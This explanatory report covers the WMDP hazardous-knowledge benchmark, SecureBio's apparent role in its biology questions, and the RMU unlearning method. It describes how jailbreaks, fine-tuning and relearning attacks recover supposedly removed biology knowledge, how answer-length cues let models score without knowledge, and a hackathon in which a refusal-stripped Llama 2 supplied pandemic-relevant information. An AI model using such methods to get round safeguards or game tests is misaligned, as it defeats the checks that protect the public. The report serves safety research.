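# SecureBio and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models

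## What is WMDP, and what part did SecureBio play in it?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions that estimates how much hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity a language model has. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released it in March 2024 with a group of outside experts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes the questions and introduces a method for removing such knowledge from a trained model. The revised set has 3,668 questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology (called WMDP-Bio) and 408 on chemistry.

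Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on the biology. It is hard to establish how much of it they did, because the paper has no statement of who contributed what.

### A test that a computer can mark

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers give to many models under the same conditions to compare their scores. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, labelled A to D. The testing software shows the model the question and the options, then records as its answer the letter to which the model gives the highest probability of coming next in the text. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, and any laboratory can rerun the test. The wording around a question can shift a model's score, so Li and colleagues used a standard testing program that presents every question in the same way.

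A model that guesses every answer will get about 25% right, which is the chance level. Over 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or 1.2 percentage points, so a guessing model will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score in that range is not evidence of knowledge.

Higher scores also include some lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. This correction is crude, because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, but it gives a better sense of the scale than the raw percentage.

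### Why a proxy?

By 2023 the large AI developers and several governments had begun to test whether models could help someone build a weapon. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, directed US officials to work on the same risk. But the developers mostly kept their tests private. Li and colleagues object that these tests were manual and each covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could do badly on them and still be useful to an attacker who took another route. They also object that outside researchers could not use the tests to compare models or to check whether a proposed safeguard worked. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told Time when the benchmark came out that laboratories had shown models could be harmful, but that nobody had a common measure of how dangerous one model was compared with another.

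A public exam containing the most dangerous questions in biology, with the right answers marked, would itself help an attacker. The WMDP team therefore wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not part of it. The "proxy" in the name refers to this use of related knowledge to stand in for knowledge that can't safely be measured directly. The approach works only if models that have the related knowledge also tend to have the dangerous knowledge, which is an empirical question.

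Much of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. A technique for modifying viruses, for example, may be useful in both gene therapy and weapons work. The authors tried to favour topics that help attackers more than defenders, because they also wanted other researchers to use the benchmark as a guide to what a model should forget.

A low score on a proxy like this is more informative than a high one. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Time gave the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, which answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, although research then suggested that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. Li and colleagues therefore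 suggest that a high score should prompt closer examination, for instance by biosecurity experts probing the model by hand.

### Two roles

The benchmark's two stated roles are to measure hazardous knowledge in AI models and to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Developers can instead filter dangerous texts out of the training data, though an attacker who can train the model further may put the material back. If unlearning removes the knowledge from a model, a jailbreak can't reveal it. Tests for unlearning existed before WMDP, but most involved deleting particular training examples or artificially chosen material. Li and colleagues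 wanted a test that used real hazards. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score towards 25% without changing its scores on general tests.

The three subjects are not equally suited to this second role. The authors use the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they doubt that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. In cybersecurity, defenders need most of the knowledge that attackers do. Biology looks more promising to them because it includes areas, such as the history of weapons programmes, that a model could lose with little harm to medicine or ordinary research. They conclude that WMDP-Bio, which covers the subject SecureBio specialises in, may be the most useful portion for reducing risk through unlearning.

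### SecureBio before WMDP

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded SecureBio, which has close ties to his research group there. SecureBio focuses mainly on pandemics caused deliberately or through the misuse of engineered biology. During 2023 it expanded its technical staff to study how language models might increase that danger, and people from SecureBio and the MIT group produced two early studies.

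In the first, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Emily Soice, Esvelt and colleagues reported on a classroom exercise at MIT. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic, and the chatbots gave them relevant leads on several of the steps. For the second, a 2023 paper on whether publicly releasing future models would put pandemic agents within many people's reach, Anjali Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon. Participants put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The ordinary version mostly refused. The other, which had been further trained to remove its refusals, gave some participants nearly all the key information they wanted.

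Neither study had a comparison group that looked for the same information with a search engine alone. If such a group would have found as much in the same time, the chatbots made no difference to what an attacker could do. I think neither study can therefore support any claim about how much risk the chatbots added. The hackathon still shows that retraining can undo the safeguards of an open-weight model, because it compared a model with its safeguards against the same model without them.

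SecureBio's researchers knew of the better design by early 2024. On 2 February, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) sent comments on AI and biosecurity to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency drafting guidance on AI risk. They described exercises by OpenAI and the research institute RAND that did use an "internet-only" baseline, and cited both to support the judgement that the models of the day did not seem to increase biological risk significantly. They worried about how fast models were improving, and wanted tests that agencies could repeat as models changed, with continuous measures of performance, so that a dangerous ability would be less likely to come as a surprise.

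The same comments contain a proposal that closely resembles WMDP-Bio. Esvelt and colleagues recommended a multiple-choice benchmark specific to biosecurity, modeled on MMLU, a widely used exam of general academic knowledge. Its topics would include viral vectors, reverse genetics and potential pandemic pathogens. WMDP-Bio, which appeared a month later, covers all three. Experts could hardly have written and checked thousands of questions in a month, so the project must have been well under way, and Gopal was probably describing work in progress rather than proposing a new project.

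They did not think multiple choice was sufficient, either. They planned to use it as an easy-to-run first check of what a model knows, followed by open-ended questions graded by a second model, and then practical tasks that test whether a model can solve concrete problems in biology.

### Who did what

The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners that the Center convened with Scale AI. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* also presents the benchmark as a partnership between the Center and Scale AI. The launch post does not name SecureBio or any other member of the consortium.

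The two lead organisations also funded the benchmark. Time reported that they paid the experts $200,000 in total, and Li and colleagues put the cost of development at over $200,000. That is roughly $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release, including the checking. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed the unlearning method, and nothing connects SecureBio with that part of the work.

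SecureBio's part in WMDP has to be inferred, mostly from the list of more than fifty authors. Gopal, who lists both MIT and SecureBio as affiliations, shares second authorship with two people from Scale AI. Nathan Helm-Burger and Rassin Lababidi list only SecureBio, while Lennart Justen also lists MIT and Andrew Liu also lists Harvard. Esvelt is an author too, but lists only MIT. Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and Esvelt had all co-written the hackathon study, and Geetha Jeyapragasan, who worked on that study and signed the comments to NIST, appears in the acknowledgements. In effect, much of the team behind SecureBio's earlier work on language models went on to work on WMDP.

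Gopal also spoke to Time about the work, giving the most direct account available of what it involved. Gopal said that much of the experts' effort went into finding questions that would reveal dangerous knowledge in a model but still be safe to publish. In biosecurity one has to be "quite careful about the types of information you're disclosing", since a question alone can point readers towards the worst threats. These remarks suggest first-hand experience of the problem, but they do not show which questions Gopal or anyone else at SecureBio wrote.

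SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, an undated page about its AI work, lists the WMDP paper under further reading, along with the two 2023 studies and the comments to NIST. The citation shortens the author list to Li, Pan and Gopal and does not describe how the work was divided.

It is therefore documented that SecureBio staff were authors, that one of them held a senior place among the authors, and that this person worked on making the questions publishable. It is reasonable to infer that SecureBio also led the biology portion or wrote most of it, because it is the only biosecurity organisation among the authors' affiliations and the topics of WMDP-Bio closely match its earlier proposals. However, Li and colleagues credit the questions only to "academics and technical consultants". They also report that they consulted external biosecurity experts when choosing the topics and had at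 least two experts from different organisations check every question. Even if SecureBio's staff drafted all of the biology questions, other people helped determine the final set. It is therefore fair to say that SecureBio co-developed WMDP-Bio, but not to call it "SecureBio's benchmark".

### Two versions of the benchmark

The WMDP question set changed during 2024, which matters when comparing results. The March release had 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT. A revision later that year removed 489 questions, about 12%, leaving 3,668, and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU. The published conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, has the smaller total. The paper gives no reason for dropping the questions, which may have been faulty, redundant or too sensitive.

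The change moved scores a little. Yi-34B-Chat, an open-weight model, went from 76.3% to 75.3% in biology and from 45.8% to 49.7% in cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B, a smaller model, went from 65.5% to 63.7% in biology. Differences of this size hardly matter when a method lowers a model's score from 75% to 31%, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The revised paper mixes old and new material. Its abstract and main results concern RMU and the 3,668 questions, but its conclusion still refers to CUT, and some of its charts use data from the first release. A copy's date does not settle which version a result comes from, because even the text that cites White House documents from 2025 contains these leftovers. The safest way to tell which version of the benchmark produced a result is by the number of questions behind it. The revised set has 1,273 questions in biology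 and 3,668 in all.

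## How were the biology questions chosen, and do they track dangerous knowledge?

Li and colleagues based the biology questions on a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. They think AI could make biology more dangerous by giving more people access to existing threats, or by opening up new areas of biology through new knowledge and faster experiments. A question with a known answer can only test existing knowledge, so WMDP-Bio mainly concerns wider access.

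### From threat model to questions

The threat model starts with ideation, in which an attacker plans an attack and chooses a biological agent. The attacker then enters a loop that biological engineers call design, build, test and learn. They obtain a blueprint for the agent, try to make it, measure its properties, and use the results to revise the design. The last step is release. Most of the questions concern agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic, because the authors expect advances in synthetic biology to increase the risk from these agents the most. A smaller number concern highly lethal agents that do not spread.

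The questions fall into six categories:

| Category | Questions | Share of WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens | 233 | 18% |
| Dual-use Virology | 228 | 18% |
| Viral Vector Research | 228 | 18% |
| Expanding Access | 135 | 11% |
| Bioweapons & Bioterrorism and Reverse Genetics & Easy Editing, together | 449 | 35% |

The question categories cover the stages of the threat model unevenly. Li and colleagues assign three categories to ideation (historical weapons, enhanced pathogens and viral vectors) and two to building (reverse genetics and expanding access). Some questions about laboratory measurements cover testing and learning. They name no topics for the design stage, and they deliberately added nothing on releasing a pandemic agent beyond what the historical questions contain.

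A WMDP-Bio score is a plain average over all of these questions, so each category counts in proportion to its number of questions, regardless of how much it matters to an attacker. A model that knew every answer except those in Expanding Access, where it had to guess, would still score about 92%, although it might lack knowledge that an attacker needs. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, by Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), similarly argues that existing biology benchmarks in general use separate questions that often fail to capture how the parts of a threat depend on one another. Ackerman and colleagues were proposing their own benchmark, but the calculation above supports their criticism in the case of WMDP-Bio.

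### Three levels of hazard

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green is general biology of the kind in a school textbook, and a model should keep it. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone make a weapon. Yellow lies in between and includes expert-level virology. WMDP tests only yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues hope that removing the yellow knowledge from a model will also remove the red and leave most of the green.

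To qualify, a question should be about a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is an earlier step towards it, as research on enhancing existing pathogens is to developing new ones, in the authors' example. A neighbour is a closely related subject, and a component is one part of the hazardous knowledge. The authors illustrate neighbours with chemistry and components with cyberweapons.

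Some of these relations are better evidence than others. If nobody can build a certain weapon without a particular component or precursor, a model that knows nothing about it can't give complete instructions for the weapon. But a model can easily know one of two neighbouring facts and not the other, so a question about a neighbour is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues count their questions by category and not by relation, which makes it hard to tell how much WMDP-Bio relies on questions about neighbours.

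Time printed one question from the first release. The model must pick the characteristic feature of the Epstein-Barr virus, a common virus that causes glandular fever, that researchers often exploit when they study herpesviruses. The answer would be of little use to an attacker, but a model that gets it right has probably absorbed a fair amount of research literature on viruses, and some of that literature is more worrying.

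### Publishing a test of what should stay private

The team checked the questions for sensitive content as well as quality. Experts first flagged any question that seemed sensitive given their own view of the risks, and the team immediately excluded every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, and two more experts then judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export-control law, which restricts the release of some technical information as well as the sale of goods.

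Such screening weakens the test, because the questions closest to dangerous knowledge measure it best but are also the ones with the strongest case for being withheld. Even a list of topics reveals some sensitive information, and Li and colleagues say they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology. They also say that the topics they assigned to the building step are mainly things a low-skilled person can readily find online. This is a good reason to think the questions are safe to publish, but it also means that a model that can answer them may give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

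Leaving out the most dangerous material may also distort the measurement. Ackerman and colleagues point out that many benchmarks replace the pathogens most closely associated with weapons programmes with less sensitive ones. There is usually less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen, but there may be a lot about its history as a weapon. A model trained on that information could know more or less about the controlled pathogen than its score on the substitute suggests. WMDP-Bio avoids part of this problem because it has a category on historical weapons.

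Ackerman and colleagues include sensitive agents in their set of 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. They supply no answer key, which makes the set less useful to an attacker but means experts have to grade a model's responses by hand. WMDP's public answer key allows automatic grading, but its questions have to be less sensitive.

### The 122 withheld questions

While writing the benchmark, the team withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, about one for every ten in the revised public set. With these, the team could test whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. If they are, a model's score on them should predict its score on the withheld ones.

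Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on both sets before and after applying their unlearning method. Its score on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its score on the private questions was similar to its public score both times.

The private score fell after unlearning, at least in this model. This suggests that unlearning removed sensitive knowledge as well as the mild knowledge in the public questions, which is evidence against one way the proxy could have failed.

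But the authors tested only one model, before and after a single intervention, and two data points cannot show how closely the scores track each other across models. The private set is also small, with only 122 questions. For a score near 64%, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 122), or 4.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gap of several points. After unlearning, a score of 31% on the private questions would be only about 1.6 standard errors above guessing, too little to show whether the model could still answer some of them without guessing.

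People on the same project wrote both sets of questions in the same four-choice format, probably from similar papers. Anything that helps a model with one set, including skill at taking tests, is therefore likely to help it with the other. A more convincing test would compare the WMDP-Bio scores of many models of different ability with their performance on open-ended or practical tasks written by somebody else.

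This experiment shows only that one model's answers to some multiple-choice questions got worse along with its answers to others, but Li and colleagues cite it as empirically demonstrating that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. When they announced the benchmark, they also said that unlearning had removed the model's knowledge of the private questions. A fall in accuracy does not establish this, because a model may still hold knowledge that it can no longer use.

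### Questions that give away their answers

Such comparisons assume that a correct answer reflects knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption because they needed a reliable measure for an experiment on filtering training data. They showed three language models the four options for each WMDP-Bio question but not the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice chance. Always picking the longest option scored 46%.

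Under the correction for guessing used earlier, a score of 46% would correspond to knowing 28% of the answers, but the rule doesn't use knowledge of any of them.

All three models chose the correct option without seeing the question in 405 cases, or 32% of the benchmark. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions. If each had kept its actual success rate but succeeded independently of the others, all three would have been right on about 180. The models must therefore have been responding to many of the same features of the options.

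The models could have memorised the benchmark, since WMDP is public. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, partly to guard against this, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP was released. It scored the highest of the three models.

The figure of 405 may still overstate the problem. When the options are complete statements about viruses, a model may use its knowledge to recognise the only true one without seeing the question. But the audit does not count questions that only two of the models could guess, so some of the other 868 are probably flawed.

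A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the 405 shortcut questions and 43.2% on the other 868. After correction for guessing, removing the shortcut questions lowers the estimated share of answers it knew from 37% to 24%. Some of this drop may come from removing questions that were easy for legitimate reasons. Still, the score on the 868 questions is a better basis for estimating how much a model knows.

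O'Brien and colleagues also made a version without visible options. The testing software presents each possible answer separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it, adjusts for length and records the most probable one. The model can't compare the options, so it loses many of the cues. This version has 1,076 questions, because the other 197 make no sense without visible options.

### How experts do on the same questions

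A model that has memorised text from biology papers may do as well on the questions as one that understands the subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data too. They suggest that future benchmarks use papers published after a model's training ended, or questions whose answers are difficult to look up.

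In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) also judge that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. They think many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. They suggest this may be because the team designed the benchmark with unlearning in mind and did not optimise it for practical laboratory knowledge.

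Human scores help show how hard the quiz is. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives an expert baseline of 60% on WMDP, against about 87% for o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. These are probably scores for biology alone, though the article gives them for WMDP in general. GPT-4 had reached 82% in biology but only 55% in cybersecurity, so an overall score of 87% would have required a very large improvement. Ho and Berg also compare models with a human baseline for WMDP-Bio, taken from a 2025 paper by Dev and colleagues. They find that models had clearly passed expert baselines on most public biology benchmarks.

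An expert score of 60% suggests that the questions are not trivial, but a model that scores higher may not be better at biology than the experts. The questions cover several specialities and often depend on details from particular papers. A virologist may never have read most of those papers, while a model may have trained on nearly all of them. Experts may also have disagreed with the official answer because it was wrong or the question was ambiguous, and a total score doesn't distinguish these cases from ignorance. The experts' score is also not very far above the 46% achieved by always choosing the longest option.

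### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Even if WMDP-Bio measured hazardous knowledge perfectly, its scores might be a poor guide to danger, because would-be attackers may fail mainly for lack of materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Li and colleagues call this a common objection and give three replies.

They argue first that the current bottlenecks may not last, because laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology are making equipment and services easier to get. This is a reason to start measuring knowledge early, but it does not show that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back now.

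Their second reply is that some knowledge helps people get around the other bottlenecks, for example by showing them how to obtain restricted materials. This answers the objection directly, but only for questions that test such knowledge. In WMDP-Bio, most of these are in Expanding Access, the smallest category in the published counts.

The last reply concerns the scale of the harm. If an attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and would then do damage *d*, the expected damage is *p* × *d*. Knowledge of a more dangerous agent raises *d*, and so raises the expected damage even if the attacker is no more likely to succeed. But the increase is proportional to *p*. If the other bottlenecks make success nearly impossible, the added risk is small unless *d* is enormous, as it could be for a pandemic.

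The objection about skill is harder to answer with a written test. Li and colleagues say their questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. Ho and Berg distinguish this from somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire through laboratory work. Multiple-choice tests generally do not measure that skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate its importance, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

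It is still unclear whether harder questions track dangerous knowledge. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. They describe those tasks only as "theorized to be relevant" to real-world risks.

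Ho and Berg conclude that answering the sceptics will probably require trials in which people do physical laboratory work with and without AI. But these trials would exaggerate the danger if the task were too simple or if the organisers provided a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. They could also understate it, because a real attacker might be more determined than a volunteer and spend much longer on the attempt.

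## How does RMU remove knowledge, and does the removal last?

Li and colleagues preferred unlearning to refusal training because jailbreaks and fine-tuning can both get past refusals. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller body of text. Some developers sell it as a service without handing over the model's parameters, so even closed models can be fine-tuned. Li and colleagues also suggested that developers offer the original model to approved users, such as virologists, and the unlearned one to everyone else.

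All of this depends on whether unlearning really takes the knowledge out.

### How CUT became RMU

Both of the team's methods change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. The first method, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to be typical of a novice. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, published with the first release, described CUT as retraining a model to behave like a novice in dangerous subjects and as before in all others.

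Further experiments showed that this explanation was wrong. CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and their direction hardly mattered. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length. The simpler method, which they named RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), performed just as well. They think it works because the model's later layers can't process the oversized activations from the earlier ones.

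RMU leaves most of the network unchanged and disrupts the signals that pass through it, so the resulting model differs from a novice, who never learned the facts.

### The two losses

RMU is itself a kind of fine-tuning. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training will update. Let h(t) be the updated model's activation at a chosen layer ℓ when it reads token t (a word or part of a word), and let h₀(t) be the frozen model's activation at the same point. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

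- forget loss: F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text
- retain loss: R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless text
- total loss: L = F + α·R

Here u is an arrow of length one in a random direction, which the method picks once and keeps fixed. The number c sets the length of the target arrow, and α sets how much weight to give changes on harmless text. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The forget loss therefore pulls every hazardous activation towards the same large, meaningless target, while the retain loss holds the harmless ones where they were.

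A toy example with two-number activations shows how the forget and retain losses balance. Suppose the activation on a hazardous token is (1, 0) and the target is (6, 8), which has length 10. The forget loss is (6 − 1)² + (8 − 0)² = 89. If the activation on a harmless token has drifted by 0.1, the retain loss is 0.01, and with α = 1,200 it adds 12, for a total of 101. A drift of 0.27 on the harmless token would add as much as the forget loss. Training must therefore move hazardous activations a long way while barely moving harmless ones, which is possible only where the model already processes the two kinds of text differently.

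Li and colleagues used the value of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, with c = 6.5 and ℓ = 7. The other models needed quite different settings, including c = 300. For each model, the team calculated the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. Within those three layers, they changed only the parts that researchers believe store factual knowledge.

For biology, the hazardous text (the forget set) consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including the papers the experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. RMU never trains on the questions, because the team wanted a method that could remove a whole subject given only a sample of texts about it. But since the sample includes the questions' sources, a fall in the WMDP-Bio score is weaker evidence that RMU removed knowledge the model picked up elsewhere.

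The harmless text (the retain set) is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU did better with text unlike the forget set, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

### What RMU achieved in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models, with these results in percent:

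| Model | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. The best of them, SCRUB, lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 43.8%, and MMLU fell to 51.2%. The model's score on a test of conversation dropped from 7.33 to 1.43 with SCRUB, compared with 7.10 for RMU. LLMU and SSD left WMDP-Bio at 59.5% and 50.2% and lowered MMLU even further. The comparison is a little unfair to SCRUB and SSD, because they were designed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

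RMU did not quite reduce the models to guessing. Zephyr still scored 31.2%, about five standard errors (of 1.2 points each) above the 25% expected by chance. Either the model retained some knowledge, or it was still picking up some of the cues in the answer options.

The damage to harmless knowledge is easy to miss in the overall MMLU score. Zephyr's virology score fell to chance, although the MMLU questions cover ordinary virology that medical students learn. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, this loss would lower the total by only half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, and attribute this to using Wikitext, which gives the method no examples of biology to keep. They had hoped to remove hazardous areas of biology without much harm to medical knowledge, but these results don't support that. Giving approved users the original model would avoid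 the problem for virologists, but a student or nurse with an ordinary account would still get the weakened model.

### Removed or hidden?

Li and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the knowledge was still inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge.

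The probing test is weaker than it looks, because RMU scrambles activations and a probe reads only activations. The facts could still be in the model's parameters. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes fail on RMU models even though attack studies have extracted the knowledge from them. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

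Always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that lacked the knowledge but could read the options normally should probably score well above 25%. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose developers had kept the relevant texts out of its training data, and it scored 41%. A model treated with RMU scored 26% in the same tests. The first model may have known a few of the answers, but the gap also suggests that RMU stops a model from handling biological text properly, as well as or instead of deleting facts. If so, 25% is the wrong target for unlearning on this benchmark.

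In a more direct test, Li and colleagues applied the method from their first release to Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr is derived from. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its cybersecurity score recovered. They did not report the same test for biology.

They reply that a closed provider can always apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model on its servers and before anyone uses the result. The Center for AI Safety made the same point at the launch and said that the technique does not reduce the risk from open models. The reply is sound, but it limits the method to the developers who need it least, since a closed provider can also monitor conversations and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no control after release. Anyone who steals a closed model's parameters can fine-tune it too.

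### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The cybersecurity experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge survived RMU. The team fine-tuned the model on the same texts it was supposed to have forgotten, so the training may have taught the material again. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that separates the two explanations.

They collected independent facts, so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, split them into two groups, retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If unlearning had deleted the facts in the second group, the retraining should not bring them back, since the first group contained nothing about them. If unlearning had only taught the model to suppress a whole subject, undoing the suppression for some facts might undo it for the others.

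For the WMDP version, they filtered out questions that relied on the same information, then retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They also used the dates of twentieth-century events and questions from MMLU. Most experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods including RMU. They measured success by a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

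The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. That figure overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 64%, for example, then 88% of that is 56%, or about four-fifths of the way back from chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had evidently never been removed. Deeb and Roger repeated the test on the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and again recovered most of the lost accuracy. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model was guessing on the material it was meant to keep, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

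Some of the recovery on WMDP may not be recovered knowledge, because retraining on 628 multiple-choice questions could also teach a model to use cues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in *Deep Ignorance* when they trained models on deliberately false versions of biology papers. The models' scores often went up, and they suspect this was because the false papers made the models better at exploiting the test. But this can't explain all of Deeb and Roger's result, because the recovery was just as strong for historical dates, where the length of an answer doesn't hint at whether it is correct.

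The one exception involved invented facts. Deeb and Roger made up people with random birthdays, taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. Two of the methods had recovery rates under 35%, but RMU's was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which makes them easier to remove. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to build a test from real knowledge.

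If retraining the model on other facts brings the removed facts back, they were only hidden. If they don't come back, they may still be hidden, because the method may have hidden each fact separately, in a way that retraining on other facts does not undo.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

Many researchers have since tried to design unlearning methods that survive retraining, and they often test them on WMDP-Bio. Rosati and colleagues compared RMU with a range of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. With all of the earlier unlearning methods, including several built to resist fine-tuning, the model regained most of its WMDP-Bio accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the settings. A defence that holds up against only one version of an attack may have done so because that attack was badly tuned.

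Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified mathematical model, they estimate the share that retraining reverses along direction k as

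1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance thus takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent. Their method removes the dominant directions from the calculation of the loss, so that unlearning has to work through the minor ones.

They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0% on their WMDP-Bio questions before unlearning. RMU lowered the score to 26.7%, and retraining raised it to 49.8%. Their best combination of techniques lowered it to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%. The combination reduced the model's MMLU score only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5%, whereas RMU reduced it to 45.5%. In 2024, RMU had lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only one point, so its side effects evidently depend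 a lot on the model and the set-up.

The result is impressive, but most of the improvement came from CIR, an existing technique that Xiao and colleagues combined with their own. Without the new method, the score after retraining was 29.7%; without CIR, it was 57.5%. They also say that robustness to jailbreaks and other attacks still needs testing. It would be premature to call the problem solved, given how earlier defences fared when Rosati and colleagues varied the settings.

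*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports similar results for Zephyr-7B. A standard unlearning method lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, but retraining on just 60 samples raised it to 63%, almost exactly the original score. With the paper's proposed method, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%, which is much lower but still well above chance.

Making the removal last can also lower a model's general performance. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned to score close to 25% on WMDP. One method designed to resist relearning scored only 41.4% on MMLU, while another robust method scored 53.5%. Li and colleagues measured 58.1% for the unmodified model.

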